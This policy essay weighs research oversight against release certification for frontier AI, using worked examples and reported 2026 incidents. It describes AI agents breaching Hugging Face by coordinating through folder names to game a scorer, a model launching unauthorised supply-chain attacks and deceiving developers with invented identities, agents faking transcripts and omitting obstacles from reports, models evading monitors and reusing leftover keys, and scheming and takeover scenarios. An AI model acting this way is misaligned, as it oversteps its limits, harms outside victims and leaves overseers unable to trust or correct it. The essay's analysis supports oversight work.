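Despite these weaknesses, tests of finished models have caught serious problems. AISI gave OpenAI's models hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first but sometimes treated an automated reply as consent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

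Clearer instructions may partly remedy this problem. OpenAI's system card describes what appears to be an earlier batch of runs, in which Astra misbehaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

OpenAI had tested for much the same fault and ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its test, designed after the July attack on Hugging Face, gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack something it had no permission to touch. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be right, since OpenAI placed the opportunity inside the test set-up, whereas AISI gave the models a whole simulated internet to attack. But a certifier that used only one of these tests would have reached a different conclusion about which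 model is safer depending on the test it chose. Certifiers need several tests of each danger, some of them hidden from the developer.

AISI's main caveat is that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it knew nothing was real, the 29.2 percent figure overstates the danger. A model's awareness that it is being tested can therefore make it look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. But there are reasons not to rely on this explanation. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. AISI also found that agents in one of its July tests acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

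OpenAI knew of AISI's early results when it released Astra. AISI had tested the model without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and OpenAI relied on those filters and on monitoring to contain the behaviour. A certifier would have had to decide whether the filters and monitoring were good enough, which is a separate question from whether the model misbehaves without them.

In late September, OpenAI instead shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and explaining what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and a model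 that persists may also push past a limit. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says in a statement quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

This is good evidence that tests can detect a model getting worse, and it shows that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result even when that means giving up a launch. Comparing two versions on the same tasks is easier than proving that either is safe, because many faults in the tests affect both.

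OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its system card, as excerpted by thezvi, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Outsiders don't know the names of the two evaluations or the scores that OpenAI required, so they cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the requirements that GPT-6.1 had missed. A published standard would settle this, which is an advantage of certification over a company's private decision.

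### The charge of false security

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) accepts that certification could reduce some risks but thinks it would give "at most a false sense of security". He argues that, unlike a drug's effects, a model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs, so nobody can list the ways it might fail or estimate how likely each one is. Developers with full access to their models still can't eliminate hallucinations (confident false statements), and he doubts that officials could do better.

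If a certificate means that a model is safe without qualification, Lyons is right. The statistical bound and the conflicting tests of Astra support him, and AISI itself calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". But he offers no evidence that a certificate would make people relax. They would have less reason to relax if it listed the dangers the certifier had tested for, the test conditions and the approval's expiry date.

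His preferred alternative also relies on tests. He praises Anthropic for withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public after in-house testing showed what it could do to computer security. Tests good enough to justify a company's refusal to release a model are also good enough to justify a certifier's refusal to approve it. His objection is much stronger against a certifier's approvals than against its refusals. Litigation, which he also recommends, would add evidence about real harms, but only after they had happened.

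### What could support an approval

Supporters of certification can accept that test scores are not enough and propose approving a model on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer writes the argument, an independent party reviews it, and everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A developer with 3,000 clean test runs would have to explain why those runs resemble real use and why the model's awareness of tests does not make the results unreliable. A reviewer could reject the explanation even if every score was perfect.

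A safety case can also expire. In one illustration, the developer's case allows for the improvement expected over a year in the tools around the model, and for further training that uses up to 10 percent as much computing as pretraining did. If changes exceed either allowance, the developer must write a new case. An expiry rule like this accounts for many changes after testing that an ordinary certificate would miss.

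The same illustration defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of thumb, direct evidence of meeting that target would take 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the case for safety has to rest almost entirely on argument. The simplest argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. OpenAI can no longer say that about Astra and cyberattacks, so it would have to show that its safeguards hold or that the model won't use its abilities. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for such systems. They also report that critics in other industries say safety cases, too, create false assurance, because they are so hard to write and review well. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence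 on whether they are.

Evidence from training could partly make up for what these tests can't show. METR was reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training the model on the content of its chain of thought, so that it would not learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI had also caught and shared incidents from internal use. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could notice this misbehaviour, it would probably notice something worse. METR said it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

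About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra misbehaved much less in OpenAI's tests, voiced more suspicion of them, and revealed less about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Better alignment could explain the drop in misbehaviour, but so could better concealment. METR considers it "impossible to validate" from traditional tests before release that a model isn't just getting better at evading monitors, because an examiner needs deep access to the developer's systems. This supports premise R2 of the case for research oversight, that tests of a finished model cannot establish safety on their own. METR had only limited independence in June, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on secret information. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

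Staged release provides evidence from real use, so a certifier has less need to worry about a model that recognises tests. Anthropic, for example, gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview while it withheld the model from the public, as Lyons describes. If a limited release brings 10,000 uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent will produce about ten failures a day, enough for an attentive developer to notice. A month without a failure would bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.001 percent. But the first users may not resemble the public, and staged release doesn't help with dangers so severe that even one failure would be unacceptable.

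The developer also has to notice the failures. OpenAI uses another model to monitor all of Astra's work for outside users that involves tools, and this model reads both Astra's actions and its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded such monitors when OpenAI told it to. Detection is also only useful if someone acts on it quickly. On 20 September a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. A certifier could require a faster response for approval and check it with unannounced drills.

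## Whether harm arises before release or after it

Premise R1 of the case for research oversight is that serious harm can occur before release, and the events of 2026 leave little doubt that it can. The share of the total danger that arises before release is much less clear. The choice between the two policies depends heavily on that share, because certification can only prevent harm that follows a release.

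### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each task, a model must break into software through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents, the copies of the models working on these tasks, from the internet and from one another.

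METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Some tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability could not be exploited, and many agents with such tasks looked for a way to cheat. They all downloaded software packages from the same server. On 8 July an agent began leaving messages on it in the form of folder names. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were taking part, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

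The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden strings, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained in an unintended way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

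Two models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and certification would not have stopped either of them. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, which only a small number of its staff used for research. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated the break-in on a different Hugging Face server process, and others took rows of private data. These agents ran without the commercial version's safeguards, so a certificate for that version would not have covered them.

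To find out whether a model can hack, a certifier depends on somebody letting it try with its safeguards off. A certification law that led to more of these tests would create more chances for an accident, unless it also regulated how developers contain them, which would be a form of research oversight.

### What a supervisor could have noticed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's own account, on 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used a vulnerability in the server to reach the internet, and around then one of OpenAI's teams saw both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that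 the run didn't need to stop.

The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day OpenAI discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. The company fixed the security holes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

A supervisor who knew all this could have forbidden the restart until OpenAI understood how the agents were communicating. A duty to report incidents would probably have been too slow. Kwon and Casper give the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's law, which takes effect in 2027. If the 5 July discovery had counted as a reportable incident, California's deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack, and New York's on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet.

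An examiner already working inside the company would have had a better chance. But OpenAI's incident responders had much of the evidence, and the leaders responsible for incidents still did not realise how significant the messages were. Access would have helped only if the examiner had recognised what the agents were doing and had the authority to stop the tests.

### Other breaches and misuse by customers

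Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of those models was internal only, and Anthropic launched another, Claude Mythos 5, in June. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health portal in June. Certification doesn't cover a developer's own tests, so it makes little difference in cases like these whether customers can already use the model.

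A spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a clear case of harm after release. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few of them. The attackers told the model it was doing defensive work for a security firm and split the job into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

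Certification would at least have applied here, since the attackers needed a model that its developer offered to outsiders. A certifier could have tried the same disguise before approving the model, but might have missed it. Anthropic caught the campaign by watching how customers used their accounts, so the most useful condition of approval might have been good monitoring after release. Research oversight would have helped less directly, for example by revealing that the company's own testers had already found the trick.

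### What a count of cases can show

The Hugging Face attack is very well documented, and it is enough on its own to show that harm can occur before release. But counting the cases before and after release doesn't establish which stage is more dangerous.

Calculating a rate of harm requires a measure of how much the models were used, and the public has no good measure of internal use. A rate is hard to calculate even for a single test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. These failures were not independent because the agents recruited one another, and a slightly better-isolated server might have prevented nearly all of them. They could therefore be counted as one incident or as hundreds, one for each agent.

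The two kinds of harm are also discovered in different ways, since outsiders seldom see what an internal model does. The Hugging Face attack became public because it had an outside victim. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. If the agents had only sabotaged OpenAI's research, nobody outside the company would have noticed. Misuse by customers can stay hidden too, particularly with open-weight models, since the developer has no record of what people do on their own computers. The published cases can't show at which stage harm is undercounted more.

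Developers also influence how thoroughly outsiders investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and its partner Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR says the permitted period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR also found that agents had faked parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An overseer who relied on the company's logs would have to consider that a model might have altered them.

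A count of incidents also doesn't measure their severity. Governments worry most about catastrophes that have not happened either before or after a model's release, such as an engineered pandemic. The number of smaller harms, such as stolen passwords, is poor evidence of how likely those catastrophes are.

### Harms that need no release

Theft is the simplest danger that certification doesn't address. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable threat. In his June plan, Amodei proposes letting the government block releases, and he also asks developers to secure the whole development environment against outsiders and insiders and to give an agency the details on request.

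A company may also conceal how capable its models have become. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their work helps the leading company get further ahead. This gives the company a reason to keep its best model to itself. Stix and colleagues expect some models to be used only inside the company that built them. They fear that a company, or a few people within it, could accumulate enough power this way to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

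Their other main scenario concerns models that help build their successors. Suppose a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, which researchers call scheming. The company, unaware of this, uses the model to automate AI research or even to replace some of its safety researchers. This gives the model access to computing and other resources, which it can use for its own goals while helping to decide how the company trains the next model. A certifier who later tested the successor would be looking for a flaw introduced months earlier, perhaps by a model that had since been retired.

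These are scenarios, and the evidence for them is indirect. OpenAI's report contains a milder version of the problem. The research agents that built the July message board had been trained during the weeks when earlier agents were already using the server to exchange notes and reach the internet. They could plausibly have learned the habit in training, though the report doesn't establish this. On 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. One model's undetected misbehaviour can therefore make it easier for the next model to misbehave, even if neither planned it.

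Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely developers supervise such work. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay based on public materials, says that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety test results, mostly without monitoring. Stix and colleagues had found no public evidence of how much scrutiny internal models receive. After the July attack, OpenAI promised to monitor its research more, which suggests that it had done too little before.

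Developers can be unsure of their own models' abilities as well. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were uninformative because Opus 4.6 had done too well on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An overseer could ask for a larger survey or for records of what the model had done.

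### The gap between internal and public models

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the public still didn't have it four months later, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. The natural comparison is Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February.

METR's measurements suggest a gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but they are compatible with a large difference or none. METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours because its test suite has too few tasks that long. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

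Indexes that combine many benchmarks give a clearer estimate. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scores about 153 points and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gap is roughly six months of progress. Anthropic's fitted growth rate after Opus 4.6 is 67.4 points a year, which implies that two months brought more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and finds Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. That trend covers the whole industry, so the result doesn't directly measure Anthropic's internal lead. Half a year is still a reasonable guess for that lead in the spring of 2026.

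That gap arose because Anthropic voluntarily held the model back, but a certification law could make such gaps routine. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 45 days, about Anthropic's pace between July and October, and wants to release each one immediately. If every model must first pass a 90-day review, the company can continue its research during the review and will have finished two newer models by the time the public gets the first. If progress is also 1.9 times as fast as it used to be, which was METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the company will make about as much progress in those 90 days as it used to make in 170.

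*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's public release could make the worst outcomes more likely. According to the essay, the model most likely to seize power would be one that earlier internal models had helped to build, and its goals would depend on theirs. Delaying that model's release would be too late to change its goals. During the delay, the public and most of the government would have a poor idea of what AI could do, and outside safety researchers would be studying obsolete models. The essay recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows its development and internal use.

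There are good objections to early release, several of which the essay raises itself. A delay gives defenders time to repair software before criminals get a better hacking tool, so it probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release also lets rival developers use a model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs, which speeds up the race. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the educational value of releasing it is a weak argument. The essay's case for early release depends on its judgement that the danger of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos is quite low.

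A legislature could avoid much of the problem by making the waiting period for internal use run at the same time as the certifier's review. The company then could not use the new model to improve its successors until the public also had access.

### Adding up the risk

The choice between overseeing research and certifying models depends on when the harm arises, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk of serious harm over some period is 2 percent before release and 3 percent after it, or about 5 percent in total. Suppose also that research oversight halves the risk before release and cuts the later risk by a fifth, because better-run research produces somewhat safer models. Certification doesn't reduce the risk before release but cuts the later risk by 60 percent.

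With oversight alone, the risk before release falls to 1 percent and the risk after it to 2.4 percent, for a total of 3.4 percent. With certification alone, the figures are 2 percent and 1.2 percent, for a total of 3.2 percent. With both policies, the risk after release is 3 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.96 percent, and the total is 1.96 percent.

Now suppose the same 5 percent consists of 4 percent before release and 1 percent after it.

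| Risk before and after release | Neither policy | Oversight alone | Certification alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 5% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.96% |
| 4% and 1% | 5% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 2.32% |

Certification is slightly better in the first case and much worse in the second, although neither policy's effectiveness has changed. With these effects, oversight is the better single policy whenever the risk before release is more than four-fifths of the risk after it. Two people who agree about how well each policy works can therefore still disagree about which to adopt, because one worries about customers being hacked after release and the other about automated research before it.

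The widening gap can be added to the model. In the first case, certification's advantage over oversight is only 0.2 percentage points, so oversight alone would be better if slow reviews raised the risk before release from 2 percent to more than 2.2 percent. Certification would still be better than no policy unless it raised that risk above 3.8 percent.

### Substitutes or complements

Two policies are substitutes to the extent that having one makes the other less valuable. In the first case, oversight and certification are partial substitutes. Oversight alone removes 1.6 points of risk and certification alone removes 1.8, but together they remove 3.04 points instead of 3.4, because oversight has already improved some of the dangerous models that certification would have stopped. This overlap is no reason to drop either policy, since oversight still removes 1.24 points once certification is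 in place.

But this calculation assumes that the certifier learns nothing from the overseer. A certifier who knows how a developer trained a model can choose better tests and is less likely to be misled by a good score. Suppose this information lets certification remove 80 percent of the remaining later risk instead of 60 percent. The later risk then falls to 3 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.48 percent, and the total to 1.48 percent. Together the policies remove 3.52 percentage points, more than the sum of what each removes alone.

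The two policies are complements if information from oversight raises certification's effect above 75 percent, and they remain partial substitutes below that level. This threshold is certification's original effect (0.6) divided by the share of later risk that oversight leaves (0.8), so it doesn't depend on the size of the risk before release.

No one knows whether a real certifier would gain that much. METR's work gives some reason for optimism, because METR relied on facts about OpenAI's training and internal incidents to interpret the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the certifier would have to receive the information in time and be free to act on it. If an agency supervised the research and a separate private body certified the models, trade-secret rules could prevent the agency from telling the certifier what it knew.

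The policies could also weaken each other by competing for the same few experts. Suppose that, with too few staff for both, oversight cuts the risk before release by only 30 percent and certification cuts the later risk by only 50 percent, while oversight still cuts the later risk by a fifth. In the first case the total would be 1.4 plus 1.2, or 2.6 percent, which is considerably worse than 1.96 percent but still better than either policy alone at full strength. In the second case the total would be 3.2 percent, and the government would do better to put all its experts into oversight, which would leave 2.8 percent.

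## Whether developers will look for risks they must report

A duty to report risks gives officials information, but it also gives developers a reason not to look for risks. A regulator can read test results only if the developer ran the tests, so premise R3 of the case for research oversight, that a regulator can obtain useful information about research, depends partly on what developers choose to find out. The problem is pressing because Congress might impose such a duty. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protection might win supermajorities there.

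### The value of not knowing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this problem with a mathematical model of companies whose products may harm customers. A company doesn't initially know how harmful its product is, but it can pay to find out. Customers know how much harmfulness varies across products, but not whether a particular company has tested its own. In the basic version of the model, companies aren't liable for harm, so customers buy less of anything they think is dangerous.

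If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't treat it as proof of danger because some silent companies never tested. An earlier theory predicted that companies would end up disclosing even bad results, since the safest of the silent companies would gain by disclosing, then the next safest, and so on. This doesn't happen in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because a company with a bad result can pass for one that has no result.

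Compulsory disclosure makes testing less valuable to companies because they can no longer hide bad results. It also helps companies that don't test, because customers stop suspecting them of hiding something and treat their products as average. As a result, fewer companies test, so companies know less about their products, even though they tell customers everything they know. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they found no simple condition that determines which.

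Secrecy can also encourage too much testing. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (Schweizer, 2017) finds that when disclosure is voluntary, a party with all the bargaining power often spends more on information than is best for society.

Only part of this analysis applies to frontier AI. A company still has less reason to test when it can't keep a bad result to itself. But the argument for secrecy, that it lets more good news reach buyers, matters little here. The analysis assumes that information helps customers decide what to buy and that nobody repairs a dangerous product. With AI, the worst harms could fall on people who bought nothing, and the main reason to look for a hazard is to fix it.

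### A worked example

Suppose a model has a hazard with probability 0.3. A test that always finds the hazard costs the developer $1 million, fixing it costs $3 million, and the developer's liability for leaving it unfixed is $8 million. These numbers are invented.

A developer that doesn't test has a 30% chance of paying 8, for an expected cost of 2.4. If it tests privately, it pays 1 for the test and has a 30% chance of paying 3 more for the fix. That brings its expected cost down to 1.9, so it tests.

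Now suppose the developer must report any hazard it finds, and the resulting delay costs another 4. Testing then costs 1 + 0.3 × (3 + 4), or 3.1, so the developer stops testing. Officials receive no reports, just as they would without the duty, and a hazard that the developer would otherwise have fixed stays in the model.

| Rule | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Does the developer test? |
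|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 1.9 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Duty to report, with a penalty of 4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | No |
| Duty to report, with a penalty of 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | Yes |

The last row shows what happens if the law protects prompt reports, for example by letting work continue while officials review the fix. With these numbers, the developer tests if reporting costs it less than about 1.67. Raising the developer's liability for an unfixed hazard above about 10.3 would also lead it to resume testing, even with a penalty of 4.

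In this example the penalty, not disclosure itself, discourages testing. The developer pays for harm however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability. Polinsky and Shavell show that compulsory disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, because customers who expect full compensation don't stop buying when they learn of a risk. Under a negligence rule, careful companies don't pay for harm, so customers still care about the risk and compulsory disclosure again discourages testing.

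Developers' willingness to look for risks therefore depends largely on how officials respond to the risks they report. After the government shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026, another developer could reasonably expect a large penalty if it looked for a way around its own safeguards and found one.

A company's own promises can also penalise it for finding risks. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that it couldn't do so safely. This is a good promise, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion would lose a great deal by reaching it. Thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects he would recognise the problem and then stop.

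Developers have other reasons to test. Thezvi notes that the major ones already test models before release and thinks it would be insane not to. Amodei adds recruitment as a motive. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

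OpenAI also published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra almost a year after California enacted its disclosure law. That is some evidence against a general collapse in testing, though California's law imposes no delay comparable to the one in the example. A developer seems more likely to keep running its routine tests but avoid investigating questions whose answers could halt its work.

### Requiring the test

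One remedy is to make testing compulsory as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much companies find out, it should require them to disclose everything they found. In the example, the developer would then have to pay 3.1 and would always find the hazard. The expected fine for skipping the test would have to exceed the 0.7 that the developer saves by not testing. If officials caught one offender in ten, the fine itself would have to exceed 7.

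But regulators know too little to specify everything worth testing. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them for a heavier one or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

A developer can also meet the testing requirement with a poor test. Suppose such a test costs 0.2 and finds the hazard only one time in ten. With a reporting penalty of 4, its expected cost is 2.57, made up of 0.2 for the test, 0.21 for the hazards it finds and 2.16 for those it misses. The good test has an expected cost of 3.1, so a developer that has to run some test will choose the poor one. If the reporting penalty is only 1, the expected cost is 2.48 for the poor test and 2.2 for the good one, so the developer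 will choose the good one. Reducing the penalty for reporting therefore improves testing even when the law already requires developers to test.

Open-ended research is harder to require than a test, because nobody can specify in advance what it should find. A law could make developers use a fixed share of their computing power for safety research, but a reluctant company could use it all on questions unlikely to produce bad news. An examiner inside the company would be more likely than an outsider to notice this. If a team drops a project soon after an alarming early result, the examiner can ask who decided to drop it and why.

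### Certification and the known test

A developer gains less from ignorance if a certifier will test the model anyway. Suppose the certifier pays for its own test and always finds the hazard if there is one, and the developer must then spend 3 to fix it and bear a delay that costs 4. If the chance of a hazard is 0.3, waiting for the certifier costs the developer 0.3 × 7, or 2.1 on average. Testing privately and fixing any hazard before submission still costs 1.9 on average, so the developer tests first.

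Adding a duty to report early findings can undo this. Even with the reduced penalty of 1, a developer that tests early loses 2.2, slightly more than if it waits for the certifier. The hazard would then stay in the model throughout its internal use, the period research oversight is meant to cover. A government that adopted both policies would have to cut the penalty for early reports below about 0.67, or impose a longer delay when the certifier finds a hazard first.

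Certification also gives developers a reason to train models to pass the test without making them safer. Suppose a developer could spend 0.5 to make a hazardous model pass, or 3 to remove the hazard. If it still faced liability of 8, just passing the test would cost it 8.5 in total, so removing the hazard would be cheaper. But if the certificate protected the developer in court and cut its liability to 2, just passing the test would cost only 2.5. This is a good reason to accept Amodei's view that complying with regulation shouldn't shield a company from liability. Liability can't fully solve the problem, though, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is able to pay.

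A developer may also fit its model to the test without meaning to cheat. Suppose it produces 20 equally dangerous versions of a model, each with an independent 10 percent chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. The developer might sincerely believe that the version that passed is safer than the rest. A certifier should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried on the same test, and should retest the successful one with new questions. But the certifier needs records from inside the company to know about the failed versions.

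### When the law makes another company responsible

A developer may also neglect safety because the law makes somebody else responsible for it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The two agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. Safer products earn more, but each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.

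In their simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies their formulas to an equal split of the revenue.

| Minimum safety | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Developer only: 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
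| Specialist only: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety. If the law then requires only the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must supply all of it or leave the market. The developer's profit rises, the specialist's almost disappears, and the product becomes slightly less safe than without the law.

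A weaker minimum can reduce safety further. With an equal split of revenue, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce the final safety level from 0.50 to 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues also consider a case in which the companies choose their split after learning of the 0.49 minimum. Safety again falls to 0.49, and the developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue, which leaves the specialist with no profit.

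Minimum safety requirements for both companies can double the level of safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company would do more if it could rely on the other, but without a law the specialist earns more by cutting back at the last step. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose how much to invest in performance as well as safety. Regulation again backfired when it was weak and fell mainly on the specialist.

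*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) reaches a different result using an economic model with several competing customers. One developer sells access to its AI to companies such as travel agencies, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and both they and the developer can pay for safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because its safety training makes every agency's chatbot safer but its fees capture only part of the benefit.

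In this model, minimum standards don't reduce safety. A minimum below what the agencies already invest in safety has no effect, and a higher one makes them invest more. A very strict minimum could lead the agencies to stop using the AI model, and a very strict minimum for the developer could drive it out of the market. Fines for accidents also increase spending on safety but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense.

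Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier result to the earlier model's simplified costs and lack of competition among customers. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer agrees on its share of the revenue before it invests, so it can spend less on safety without losing any of that share. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fees after it invests, when a less safe model will earn lower fees. Whether weak rules on customers backfire may therefore depend on the contracts that AI companies sign.

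Both models give a reason to regulate the developer as well as its customers, and research oversight and release certification would both regulate the developer. But the models assume that the regulator can see how safe a product is and enforce the minimum level of safety, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Neither covers a developer that would rather not find out how dangerous its AI model is.

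### Research that creates danger on purpose

Some safety researchers deliberately produce the behaviour they are worried about. For example, OpenAI tested its monitors by telling Astra to hide its abilities. A law requiring developers to report every model that evades monitoring and stop work on it would cover this experiment as well as a real failure.

Such a law would discourage this research more than it would discourage ordinary testing. In the worked example, a developer that tests for a hazard finds one three times in ten, so a reporting penalty of 4 becomes an expected penalty of only 1.2. A researcher who sets out to create the hazard will usually succeed, so the expected penalty is nearly 4. Certification poses less of a problem because it doesn't apply to a model that stays in the laboratory. Oversight can also help safety researchers, since a manager will find it harder to cut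 a team whose work the law requires.

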